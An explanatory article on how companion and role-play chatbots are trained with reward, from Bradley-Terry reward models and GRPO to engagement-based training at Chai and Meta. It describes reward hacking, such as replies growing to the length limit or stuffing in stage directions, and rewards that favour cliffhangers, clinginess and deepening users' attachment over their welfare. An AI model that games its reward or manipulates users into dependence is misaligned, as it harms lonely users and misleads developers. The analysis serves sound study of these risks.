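# Training companion chatbots for immersion and emotional appeal with reinforcement learning

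## What are companion chatbots, and how does reward shape them?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use mainly for company, emotional support, romance or role-play. It plays a friend, partner, mentor or fictional character, and the same user may talk with it for months or years. People use companion chatbots for several reasons, including loneliness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 404 regular users in which enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots were the most common reasons for continuing to use them.

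Current companions run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A model trained only to predict text has no particular manner. Developers give it one through further training, much of which uses reward, a number assigned to a reply that makes similar replies more or less likely. A companion rewarded for kind and sensible answers can behave quite differently from one rewarded for keeping the user typing.

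### The main products and their users

Luka launched Replika in 2017, reportedly as a memorial to a dead friend of co-founder Eugenia Kuyda, according to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026). Each user creates one companion, an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika and four other companion apps screen by screen and noted that Replika's diary and memory features make the character seem active even while the app is closed. Luka reported more than 40 million users in 2025, a figure repeated in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The figure presumably includes everyone who ever signed up.

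Character.AI is closer to a marketplace, where users publish characters they have written and other users choose which ones to talk to. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that US state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in an October 2026 court filing. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports roughly 21 million US accounts, over 2 million of them belonging to minors. The company filed for bankruptcy that October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A buyer won the platform at auction in early December, but a court has yet to approve the sale. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section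 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running and that no accounts of under-18s will pass to the buyer.

Chai offers a similar range of friends, mentors and fictional characters, and *Companion AI and Ethical Design* reports that it has 10 million downloads from Google's app store. The Chinese company MiniMax runs two character apps, Xingye for China and Talkie for other countries. Talkie had more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026, according to data from the tracker aicpb.com, which the Chinese portal 中华网 reproduced in *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026). Meta put AI characters inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where people already talk with their friends. Smaller apps have also multiplied, and Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

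Most people who turn to AI for company use a general assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk with AI for social purposes. Of these, 74.9 percent named a general-purpose model as their companion, 19.7 percent a dedicated companion app and 5.4 percent an assistant built into a social platform. Such conversations are still a small share of what assistants are used for. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations with its assistant Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship.

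Estimates of how many people do this range from 4 percent to a third of adults, mostly because surveys word the question differently. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 4 percent said they used chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Three percent used Character.AI, and 14 percent used Meta AI, which is Meta's general assistant and not its characters. The share who say they get emotional support from chatbots rises to one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

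British figures look much higher. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults about companionship, social interaction and emotional support together. In the past year, 33 percent had used AI for at least one of these, but only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked specifically about AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI. Of their 2,002 respondents, 20.2 percent had tried one, and 44 percent of those used it at least weekly, or about 9 percent of the whole sample. The 9 percent figure is probably too high for the country, because Enock and Margetts recruited from an online panel in which 92.7 percent had used a language model, while an Ipsos survey for the BBC put the national figure at 58 percent.

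Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent were regular users. Only 33 percent used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support, so the survey's definition of "companion" included a good deal of ordinary chatbot use. For adults, Pew's 4 percent is probably the best estimate of how many would say they go to a chatbot for company.

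### From predicting text to earning reward

Developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a love letter or a tax form equally well, and it stays in a role only while the preceding text makes that role the most likely continuation.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example replies. A character model has to speak as a given persona and stay in that role, so its examples may come from role-play or fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai's developers chose novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had led to bland replies.

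Imitation has a limit. An example shows one acceptable reply and carries no information about how much better it is than another. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, usually a second language model that outputs a score in place of words. To train it, they take two replies to the same message, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. The standard way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person picks A is

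P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.50, so the formula gives 1/1.50, or about 0.67. It predicts that about two people in three would pick A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.5 give the same answer, and equal scores give one half.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the reply the person chose. If the person chose A, the reply with the higher score, the loss is about 0.40 and the scores move a little. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.10 and the scores move about twice as far in the opposite direction. The method assumes one scale for everybody, so if half the users enjoy teasing and the other half hate it, a reward model with no information about the user will give teasing a middling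 score that fits neither group.

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model as it is. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N replies to the user's message, scores them all and sends the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues write this as

reply sent = argmax R(r), over r in {r₁, …, r_N}

where R is the reward model and "argmax" means the reply that gives R its largest value. The gain costs computing time, since the system writes N replies to send one, and it can only pick from what the model already tends to write. A reply that the model would produce once in a thousand tries turns up among four samples about 0.4 percent of the time.

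Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older algorithm for this. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same message and rewards each according to how its score compares with the others.

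A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that training pushes hard against it may find the imperfections. If pet names happen to raise the score, the policy may end up putting one in every sentence. This is reward hacking: the measured reward goes up without the improvement that developers wanted it to measure. The usual guard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

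score(reply) − β × ln(π(reply) / π₀(reply))

Here π(reply) is the probability that the policy gives to the reply, π₀(reply) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of π(reply)/π₀(reply), averaged over the policy's replies, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start has a penalty of 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.97. The penalty slows drift but does not correct the reward model's scores, so if the reward model favours clinginess, the policy still becomes clingier, though less than it would without the penalty.

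Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected replies and the same Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the score with β × ln(π(reply) / π₀(reply)). Training then raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. In basic DPO, the policy generates no new replies during training, so the method suits a developer who already has many recorded choices.

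### Three sources of reward

All these methods need a signal of which replies are good. That signal can come from a judge's opinion, a user's explicit rating or a user's behaviour.

To judge replies from outside the conversation, developers may hire people to compare them or give another language model written criteria for scoring them. Human judging is slow and expensive. Irvine and colleagues describe contractors ranking tens of thousands of replies for each system, and add that people find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are.

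The person in the conversation gives explicit ratings, as stars, a thumbs-up or an up-vote. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* reports that after 2021 Replika used a dataset of user up-votes to help select replies. Chai asked for a star rating on 5 percent of replies. Ratings capture what the user thought at that moment, but only for users who answer.

Developers can record every user's behaviour at almost no cost. Under one of the rules that Irvine and colleagues used, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Under another, it counted as unengaging if the user pressed the button for a new version. These records are called engagement signals, and developers have to guess from them what the user thought of the reply. A user may keep writing because they are enjoying the conversation or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them.

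The exchange and scores below are invented to show how much these sources can differ. At half past eleven at night, a man who lives alone types that he is going to bed and that this chat was the best part of his day. The system drafts three replies. In the first, a plain farewell, it wishes him goodnight and reminds him that he meant to ring his sister tomorrow. In the second, a compliment, it tells him that he is the kindest person it has ever talked to. In the third, a cliffhanger, it says that it has been keeping a secret from him and asks whether he wants to hear it now.

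| Reply | Judge's score out of 10 | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance that he writes again tonight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain farewell | 8 | 50% | 10% |
| Compliment | 6 | 80% | 20% |
| Cliffhanger | 3 | 40% | 70% |

With best-of-N sampling, he would receive the farewell if the reward came from the judge, the compliment if it came from ratings, and the cliffhanger if it came from behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would train the chatbot to use the highest-scoring style regularly. The rule that a reply succeeds when the user writes back works especially badly at bedtime, because the last reply before he falls asleep counts as a failure even if it was kind.

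The details of each measure matter as much as its source. A judge instructed to look for narrative appeal might well rank the cliffhanger first. A behavioural score based on whether the man came back next week, rather than whether he answered tonight, might favour the farewell.

### Influences other than reward

Much of how a companion behaves has nothing to do with reward. The clearest example is the persona prompt, a text placed before the conversation that describes the role the model should play. A jealous girlfriend on a character app may be jealous because the user who created her wrote "jealous" in the description. Irvine and colleagues use "chatbot" for the trained model and "character" for that model with a prompt for a particular role.

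Memory makes separate chats feel like one relationship. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, before February 2023, Replika recalled earlier conversations and let users label their companion a friend, mentor, partner or spouse. Users had to pay $19.99 a month for the romantic labels, so the kind of relationship they had depended partly on whether they paid.

Other apps make money in other ways. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu showed a full-screen video advertisement each time they opened a chat and a pop-up suggesting similar characters each time they closed one. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games, and it sent unprompted messages from strangers who might have been people or AI characters. All five apps in their study contained dark patterns, interface designs that steer users' choices to benefit the designer at the users' expense. Character.AI added advertising in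 mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to a declaration by its chief executive, which was reported by the news site 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Advertising ties income to time spent in the app more closely than a flat subscription does.

According to the same declaration, Character.AI saved money by further training open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own from scratch. Part of how such a companion behaves may therefore come from another company's training. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reviews research describing companions that act disappointed when a user leaves. That disappointment could come from a reward for longer chats, a line in the persona prompt or a habit of the underlying model, and a transcript will not show which.

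## How are immersion and emotional appeal turned into a reward?

When developers train a language model on mathematics or programming, a computer can check the answer or run the code, but role-play has no such check. If a user asks a chatbot playing a retired pirate whether he misses the sea, a wistful answer and a rude joke may both be good, and readers may disagree about which is better. In *CPO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) call goals such as narrative appeal and emotional resonance "inherently ill-defined".

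Developers get around this with a language-model judge that scores against a rubric, a list of what they think good role-play contains. Most of the published work on such judges comes from teams at Chinese technology companies or their university partners. That work covers research models, and the companies' products may use other rewards.

### How a small error becomes a strong signal

GRPO turns the judge's scores for a group of replies into "advantages". If the scores are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of reply i is

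Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages for every message on the same scale, so strict and generous judges produce similar updates. This works well in mathematics, where a right answer might score 1 and a wrong one 0.

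Ye and colleagues give a role-play example of how normalizing scores can go wrong. The user meets Furina, a character from the game *Genshin Impact*, feeding pigeons and asks whether she misses the opera house. The policy drafts three replies. In the first, she recalls warm but blinding stage lights. In the second, she talks about the mist of a fountain, and in the third, she is delighted that she can finally boo bad performances. The judge scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50. The mean is 0.5033 and the standard deviation is 0.0047, so the normalized advantages are about −0.7, 1.4 and −0.7.

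Scores of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.20 would give the same advantages. The formula keeps the order and relative spacing of the scores but discards the size of the gap, so a near-tie affects training as much as a clear win. A gap of 0.01 is also well within the judge's error. Ye and colleagues say a judge may score the same reply 0.8 one time and 0.7 or 0.9 another.

Larger groups do not solve this. If 15 of 16 replies score 0.50 and the other scores 0.51, the higher-scoring reply has an advantage of about 3.9. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model, but that limit applies equally to updates in the wrong direction.

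### Scoring the replies together

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), which gives the judge the whole group of replies at once, whereas ordinary GRPO gives it one reply at a time. The judge analyses each reply and ranks them all before giving each a score between 0 and 1. The rest of the algorithm stays nearly the same, including the division by the standard deviation.

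Suppose the judge ranks the three Furina replies and gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The advantages are now about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. An error of 0.01 in the middle score moves its advantage by less than 0.1, because the scores are spread out. But the method depends on a real difference between the replies. A judge that has to rank three equally good replies may still spread out their scores, and the policy will then learn from an arbitrary order.

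The judge is a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that follows a written prompt. It assesses plot creativity, plot coherence, topic continuity, character consistency, emotional development, immersion and interactivity. For immersion, it checks for descriptions that use the five senses and for details of time and place. For interactivity, it assesses whether the reply arouses curiosity and a desire to take part, and whether it would cause a faster heartbeat, held breath or a knowing smile. The judge can't measure these reactions, so in practice it rewards text that seems likely to cause them.

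Ye and colleagues also had to stop the replies from growing. Without a control on length, the average reply reached the upper limit within a few training steps, a plain case of reward hacking. They instruct the judge to punish overlong replies severely, and they also subtract a penalty by formula:

| Length of reply | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 68 tokens | 0 |
| 69 to 128 tokens | (68 − length) / 128 |
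| More than 128 tokens | −1 |

They add the penalty to the judge's score and limit the result to between 0 and 1. A 100-token reply that scored 0.7 loses 0.25 and ends up with 0.45. A reply of more than 128 tokens always gets 0.

During training, another language model, Doubao-Pro-Character, plays the user. It is instructed to be fairly passive, answer in one sentence and add nothing new to the story. The policy is instructed to drive the plot forward and make the conversation so interesting that the user wants to continue. This setup encourages the policy to take the lead, but gives it no practice with users who want to talk about a bad day at work or end the conversation.

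### How well Comparative Policy Optimization worked

To test the judge, Ye and colleagues had people score five candidate replies for each of 50 conversations. They measured the Pearson correlation between these scores and the judge's, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one.

| Judge | Replies scored separately | Replies scored together |
| --- | --- | --- |
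| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Scoring replies together helped all three judges. DeepSeek-R1's rise to 0.69 is the most impressive, but the judge used to train the policy was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.58, so its scores account for only about a third of the variation in them.

The team built a contest called CharacterArena for the trained models. It has 294 character profiles, each with a scenario written by DeepSeek-R1. Two models play the same character in the same scenario, each talking with the simulated user for 15 turns. DeepSeek-R1 then reads both conversations and picks a winner. Comparing whole conversations improves on older benchmarks, which test a model on one reply to a conversation that another model or author wrote.

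The judge in CharacterArena decides which chatbot would be more likely to keep it talking. In the Chinese prompt, the model's core goal is to draw the user into chatting on and on. The English version published beside it shortens this to attracting users. The Chinese wording is probably the one that mattered, because the work was mainly in Chinese.

Each pair of models had 50 conversations. These are the shares in which the judge preferred the CPO model:

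| Starting model | Against SFT | Against ordinary GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 54% | 68% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 66% | 68% |

CPO comes out ahead in every comparison, although a result of 54 percent over 50 conversations is effectively a draw. The test also favours CPO, because the arena uses the same character profiles that Ye and colleagues used in training, and much of its rubric repeats the training rubric. The results show that the policy learned to meet the judges' criteria, but they are much weaker evidence that it would please people or play unfamiliar characters well.

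CPO's advantage was smaller with human readers than with the judge. Three graduate students compared conversations from the 7-billion-parameter models and preferred CPO to SFT in 58 percent of cases and SFT to CPO in 36 percent, with the rest tied. That is 29 wins to 18, and fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. Against ordinary GRPO, CPO was preferred 54 percent to 39 percent. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.473, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students read conversations between two machines, so the test did not measure whether anyone felt immersed while taking part.

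Two older benchmarks help show what the training changed. On CharacterBench, which uses a trained judge to score single replies, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 3.33 after SFT to 3.49 after CPO. Its memory consistency rose from 3.15 to 3.44, but its engagement went from 3.13 to 3.11. Engagement rose by about 0.1 for the two other starting models. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with a different judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score for attractiveness rose from 3.20 to 3.30. This model's most reliable gain seems to be in keeping to the character and the story, and it is hard to say whether it became more engaging.

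Reply length may also distort results on these benchmarks. When Ye and colleagues used the same group scores for DPO, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat CPO on both benchmarks. But its replies had grown to the 128-token limit, and the team suspects that the benchmark judges favour long answers. In CharacterArena, CPO beat this DPO model 67 percent of the time.

### Training a judge on human rankings

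A general-purpose model with a good prompt takes little effort to set up, but it hasn't been trained on what people like in role-play. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained a dedicated reward model, RoleRM, on human rankings. Annotators read a character profile and a conversation, then ranked five possible replies. The team converted each ranking into pairs of replies and trained RoleRM on them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

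A ranking of five replies gives four pairs of neighbours, such as first and second, or ten pairs if every reply is compared with every other. Training on neighbours alone did not stabilise, because adjacent replies differ so little. Using all ten pairs worked better, as did comparing the best and worst replies with the rest. Removing rankings on which the annotators disagreed helped further.

RoleRM picked the reply that people preferred in 88 percent of test pairs, against 71 percent for the best general-purpose reward model and 50 percent for guessing. The test is easier than real role-play because Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Of an initial thousand pairs, 172 passed their filters. The test excludes pairs in which one reply is more exciting and the other is safer, so the 88 percent is weak evidence of how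 RoleRM handles that kind of conflict.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, addressed the noise in human choices by changing the training formula. Their reward model can also write text, so it can estimate how likely it would be to write each of the two replies itself. They use the difference as an "act-adaptive margin":

M = L(rejected reply) − L(chosen reply)

Here L is the usual loss for imitating a reply, which is high when the model finds the reply unlikely. M is positive when the model would itself be more likely to write the reply that people chose. The training loss for a pair is then

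−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − M)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Take a pair whose scores already differ by 0.7 in the right direction. With no margin the loss is 0.40. With M at 0.5 it rises to 0.60, and the model has to push the scores further apart. With M at −0.5 it falls to 0.26, and the model learns less from the pair. The method trusts human choices more when they match the model's own sense of the role, which reduces the effect of careless labels. It presumably also reduces the effect of good but surprising choices.

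Fang and colleagues trained two reward models this way, one for knowledge consistency and one for "character attractiveness", which includes emotional expression, style and interactivity. The attractiveness model agreed with human choices 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Its agreement was 63 percent for characters it had not seen in training. The attractiveness model is a real improvement on the Bradley-Terry model, which did little better than chance, but it is still an unreliable basis for training a policy.

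Part of the gain came from data the team made itself. The first version of the reward model labelled new pairs, and where the two replies were too close, the researchers made one worse, for example by removing gestures, tone and facial expressions. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to give high scores to stage directions for their own sake. Extra rounds of labelling did not always help. Starting from 4,800 labelled pairs, average accuracy rose from 61.3 to 63.1 percent after two rounds but was back at 61.3 after four.

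The reward model produced policies that scored better on the benchmarks. Fang and colleagues used its scores for DPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which reached 3.75 on CharacterEval, against 3.59 for Doubao-Pro-Character, a commercial role-play model. When they used ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards on the 7-billion-parameter model, attractiveness rose from 3.14 to 3.22, but conversational ability fell from 3.69 to 3.57.

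### Giving the judge something to reason from

Some of a judge's errors come from not knowing the character. In *R4*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model called CharacterRM and found that its consistency with human judgements was 0.87 for main characters and 0.61 for minor ones. They then built a judge that can search notes on the character's personality, feelings, relationships and goals before it decides, and they gave the policy the same ability. The new judge agreed with people on 87 percent of held-out pairs.

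The judge compares two replies at a time, so its decisions have to be converted into a score for each reply in a group. A reply's score is the share of the other replies that it beats. In a group of eight, a reply that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. A single mistaken comparison therefore changes a reply's score by only 1/7, but the judge has to make 28 comparisons to cover every pair in the group.

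Wang and colleagues built their notes from novels. On a companion app where users write their own characters, a character may have only a few lines of description to search. The gap between main and minor characters suggests that judges would be least reliable with characters described this briefly.

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Fudan University and MiniMax, gave the judge more freedom to decide what matters in each scene. The researchers had a language model explain why one reply was better in each of more than 300,000 simulated pairs. This produced 36,373 different principles, which experts reduced to 51 in 12 groups. For each new pair, the judge picks or writes principles that suit the scene, compares the replies on each one and chooses an overall winner.

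The policy in HER produces two kinds of thought. One is a hidden plan, written in the third person, for how to play the role. The other is the character's own thoughts, which are part of the reply, so the user can read them and the judge scores them. When Elizabeth Bennet meets Mr Darcy, the user might see her wonder why he is looking at her, then raise an eyebrow, then speak. Du and colleagues treat the character's private thoughts as part of what makes her believable. These thoughts also let a companion seem to feel something without saying it.

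During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each new reply with one from a frozen copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. This prevents a score difference of 0.01 from turning into a large advantage, but a slightly better reply gets the same reward as a far better one. Du and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ye and colleagues kept the penalty but set its strength, β, to only 0.001. In both projects, the results depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

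HER's judge learned a shortcut when Du and colleagues trained it on an unbalanced set of examples. It increasingly rated one reply better on every principle, and by the end of training only 6 percent of its verdicts were mixed. With a balanced set, about 70 percent stayed mixed, and accuracy on a test of 800 comparisons rose from 70 to 74 percent. The researchers also warn that a policy can earn reward through superficial features, such as wordiness or emotional vocabulary, without playing the character any better.

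A judge that scored replies separately on fixed principles agreed with experts on 60 percent of the 4,739 pairs they had labelled. Choosing principles for the scene raised agreement to 86 percent, and comparing replies in pairs with written reasoning raised it to 93 percent. It is unclear where these pairs came from, because Du and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they used no user data or signals derived from users, but their appendix on how they built the data describes explicit and implicit feedback from a deployed service.

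Reinforcement learning improved the policy modestly. The average score on CoSER, a test based on scenes from novels, was 22.9 for the untrained model, 50.9 after SFT and 53.1 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from SFT, before the judge was used to train the policy.

### What the rubrics count

All five teams reward good storytelling and some form of emotional appeal. The table sorts their criteria and adds a column for the user's welfare after the conversation, including sleep, mood, spending and relationships with other people.

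| Design | Story and character | Emotion and appeal | Safety | User's welfare afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO (Ye and colleagues) | Plot creativity and coherence, topic continuity, character consistency | Emotional development, immersion, interactivity | None in the judge's rubric | None |
| RoleRM (Ding and colleagues) | Narrative, scene changes, role consistency, following instructions, coherence over many turns | Attractiveness | Avoiding unsafe or prohibited content | None |
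| Act-adaptive margin (Fang and colleagues) | Knowledge consistency | Character attractiveness | None | None |
| R4 (Wang and colleagues) | Fluency, coherence, consistency, accurate knowledge, persona | Emotional authenticity, engagement, stylistic variety | None named | None |
| HER (Du and colleagues) | Character, action, atmosphere, plot, conflict, detail, fictional world, overall quality | Relationship development, emotional expression, dialogue and interaction | Consent, care with sensitive themes, calming conflict, no explicit content | None |

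HER comes closest to the last column. Two of its four safety principles are to put consent first, de-escalating when someone refuses, and to avoid romanticising sensitive content. These principles protect people during a scene, but they don't address patterns of use, such as a user staying up until three in the morning five nights in a row. RoleRM's safety criterion is narrower and requires safe replies that keep the user immersed.

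Some criteria could work against a user who wants to stop. Ding and colleagues tell their annotators that a reply which halts further conversation can be ranked worst. If all five replies are mediocre, the annotators should choose the one most likely to keep the dialogue going. In the earlier bedtime example, these rules would favour the cliffhanger over the plain goodnight. The same guide also rewards empathy and understanding what the user wants, so a sensible annotator might still prefer the goodnight. But because of the instruction to favour continuation, what looks like a quality ranking also partly measures engagement. The CharacterArena prompt is more open about this, since its judge predicts whether a user would stay.

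A similar problem arises with intimacy. HER's rubric rewards relationships that deepen gradually and credibly. In a scene between Elizabeth and Darcy, the relationship is between two characters, but in a companion app one of the two is the user, so the same criterion rewards the model for deepening a real person's attachment. On MiniMax's role-play benchmark, which Du and colleagues also use, models lose points for unreasonably avoiding intimacy.

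The five teams tested how well their models play characters but did not follow users over time, so their results don't show that the models make people dependent. A rubric for good fiction can reasonably leave out the reader's welfare, because suspense, strong feeling and curiosity about what happens next are ordinary pleasures. A user who wants an absorbing story is better off with a model that can tell one. The omission would matter most for users who treat the character as a partner or confidant, and a rubric provides no way to distinguish them from people who are enjoying a story.

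The omission means that the reward cannot limit dependence. If two replies get the same score and one of them makes the user more reliant on the chatbot, training will not favour the other. If the reply that encourages reliance also seems a little warmer or more dramatic, training will favour it, and GRPO can turn that small difference into a large advantage. Whether this happens in practice is an open question in all five projects. Developers could add welfare criteria to a rubric, but these judges read only a profile, a conversation and the candidate replies. A character's plea for the user to stay may be touching once, but the judge could not tell from this material if she had made the same plea every night for a month.

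## How do companies train on what users do?

A company with a live product can record what its users do and train on that, instead of asking a judge which replies are good. Chai, Meta and MiniMax have each explained how they do this. In the 2010s, before large language models, Microsoft set a simpler target that was also based on user behavior.

### From longer conversations to return visits

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion meant to form lasting emotional bonds with users. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) proposed measuring the success of such chatbots by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns in one sitting. They expected a social chatbot to reach ten or more, while a personal assistant should need only a couple of clarifying questions before it answers.

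Zhou, Li and colleagues reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that XiaoIce's conversations averaged 5 turns in 2014 and 23 in 2016, and that the average then stayed there. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's own study. Over the same two years Microsoft added voice and images and launched XiaoIce in Japan and the United States, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from better replies.

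A chatbot may lengthen a session with tricks such as repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people will want to talk to it again. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged session length over one to six months of conversations. They also tracked the number of active users, which matters because people who have left no longer affect the average.

The longest text conversation Microsoft's team found lasted 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. To protect users' health, the company set a 30-minute timeout on each session to force short breaks, even though the team was aiming for longer sessions.

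Long sessions and frequent visits do not always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest sessions came back less often than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions. This is only a correlation, and people who like long chats may differ in many other ways from people who like short ones.

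Chai found a similar split in a randomized experiment. Its developers had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and a record of what the user did next. They counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages, and a K of 2 worked best. If a user left after the chatbot's fifth reply, for example, a K of 1 would count only that reply as a failure, while a K of 2 would also count the fourth.

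Chai's reward model had 124 million parameters, compared with the chatbot's 6 billion, and it picked the highest-scoring of four candidate replies to each message, a method called best-of-N sampling. When the reward model was trained on 24 million labelled replies, conversations were about 50 percent longer than without one. Choosing from 16 replies lengthened them by about another 14 percent but took four times as much computation. Each extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3 percent.

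Irvine and colleagues then followed new users for 30 days with three different reward models. The changes are relative to users who had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that avoided regenerations barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users as the model that predicted further messages. A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the worse model, even for its own commercial goals.

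Chai's best-known claim is that its method made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised retention by more than 30 percent. The two figures come from different tests, since no group in the 30-day test had conversations as much as 25 percent longer. The retention figure is a relative change, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise still be active on day 30, a 30 percent rise means 13 would be.

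Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, so a four-star rating carries little information. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict three or more lengthened conversations by about 10 percent. This suggests that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding perfect ones.

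Chai has since added methods that change the model itself. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, and the company credits better AI for its growth in "monetization and engagement". According to the podcast Latent Space, Chai has cut its A/B tests from three or four weeks to three or four hours and deploys more than 100 models a week. Tests that short can measure conversation length but not whether users return a month later.

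### Meta's training cycle

Meta's account is much more detailed. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and share on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight over the following eight months. The stated goal is to increase engagement. Each version goes through the same cycle.

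The cycle starts with conversations from the chatbot version in use. Software removes those that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. At least 10 percent of the sample must be opening exchanges, because Meta considers first impressions critical. No character may supply more than 3 percent of the sample.

Annotators then read a conversation, or chat with the character themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Meta filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to favour replies just for their length or emojis.

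Meta trains preference models on the annotators' choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It trains separate user-signal models on ordinary users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether someone will write again within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. The preference models provide the main reward, but the newest one that Nie and colleagues tested agreed with annotators on only 75 percent of pairs from recorded conversations and 65 percent of pairs from live chats. Earlier ones did little better than chance on live chats that Meta collected after training them, so the company needs new comparisons for every cycle.

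The next step is rejection sampling. It works like Chai's best-of-N sampling, except that the highest-scoring reply must also pass a threshold and is used as a training example instead of being shown to a user. Meta fine-tunes its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these replies together with examples for safety, image generation and general ability. It then uses DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style.

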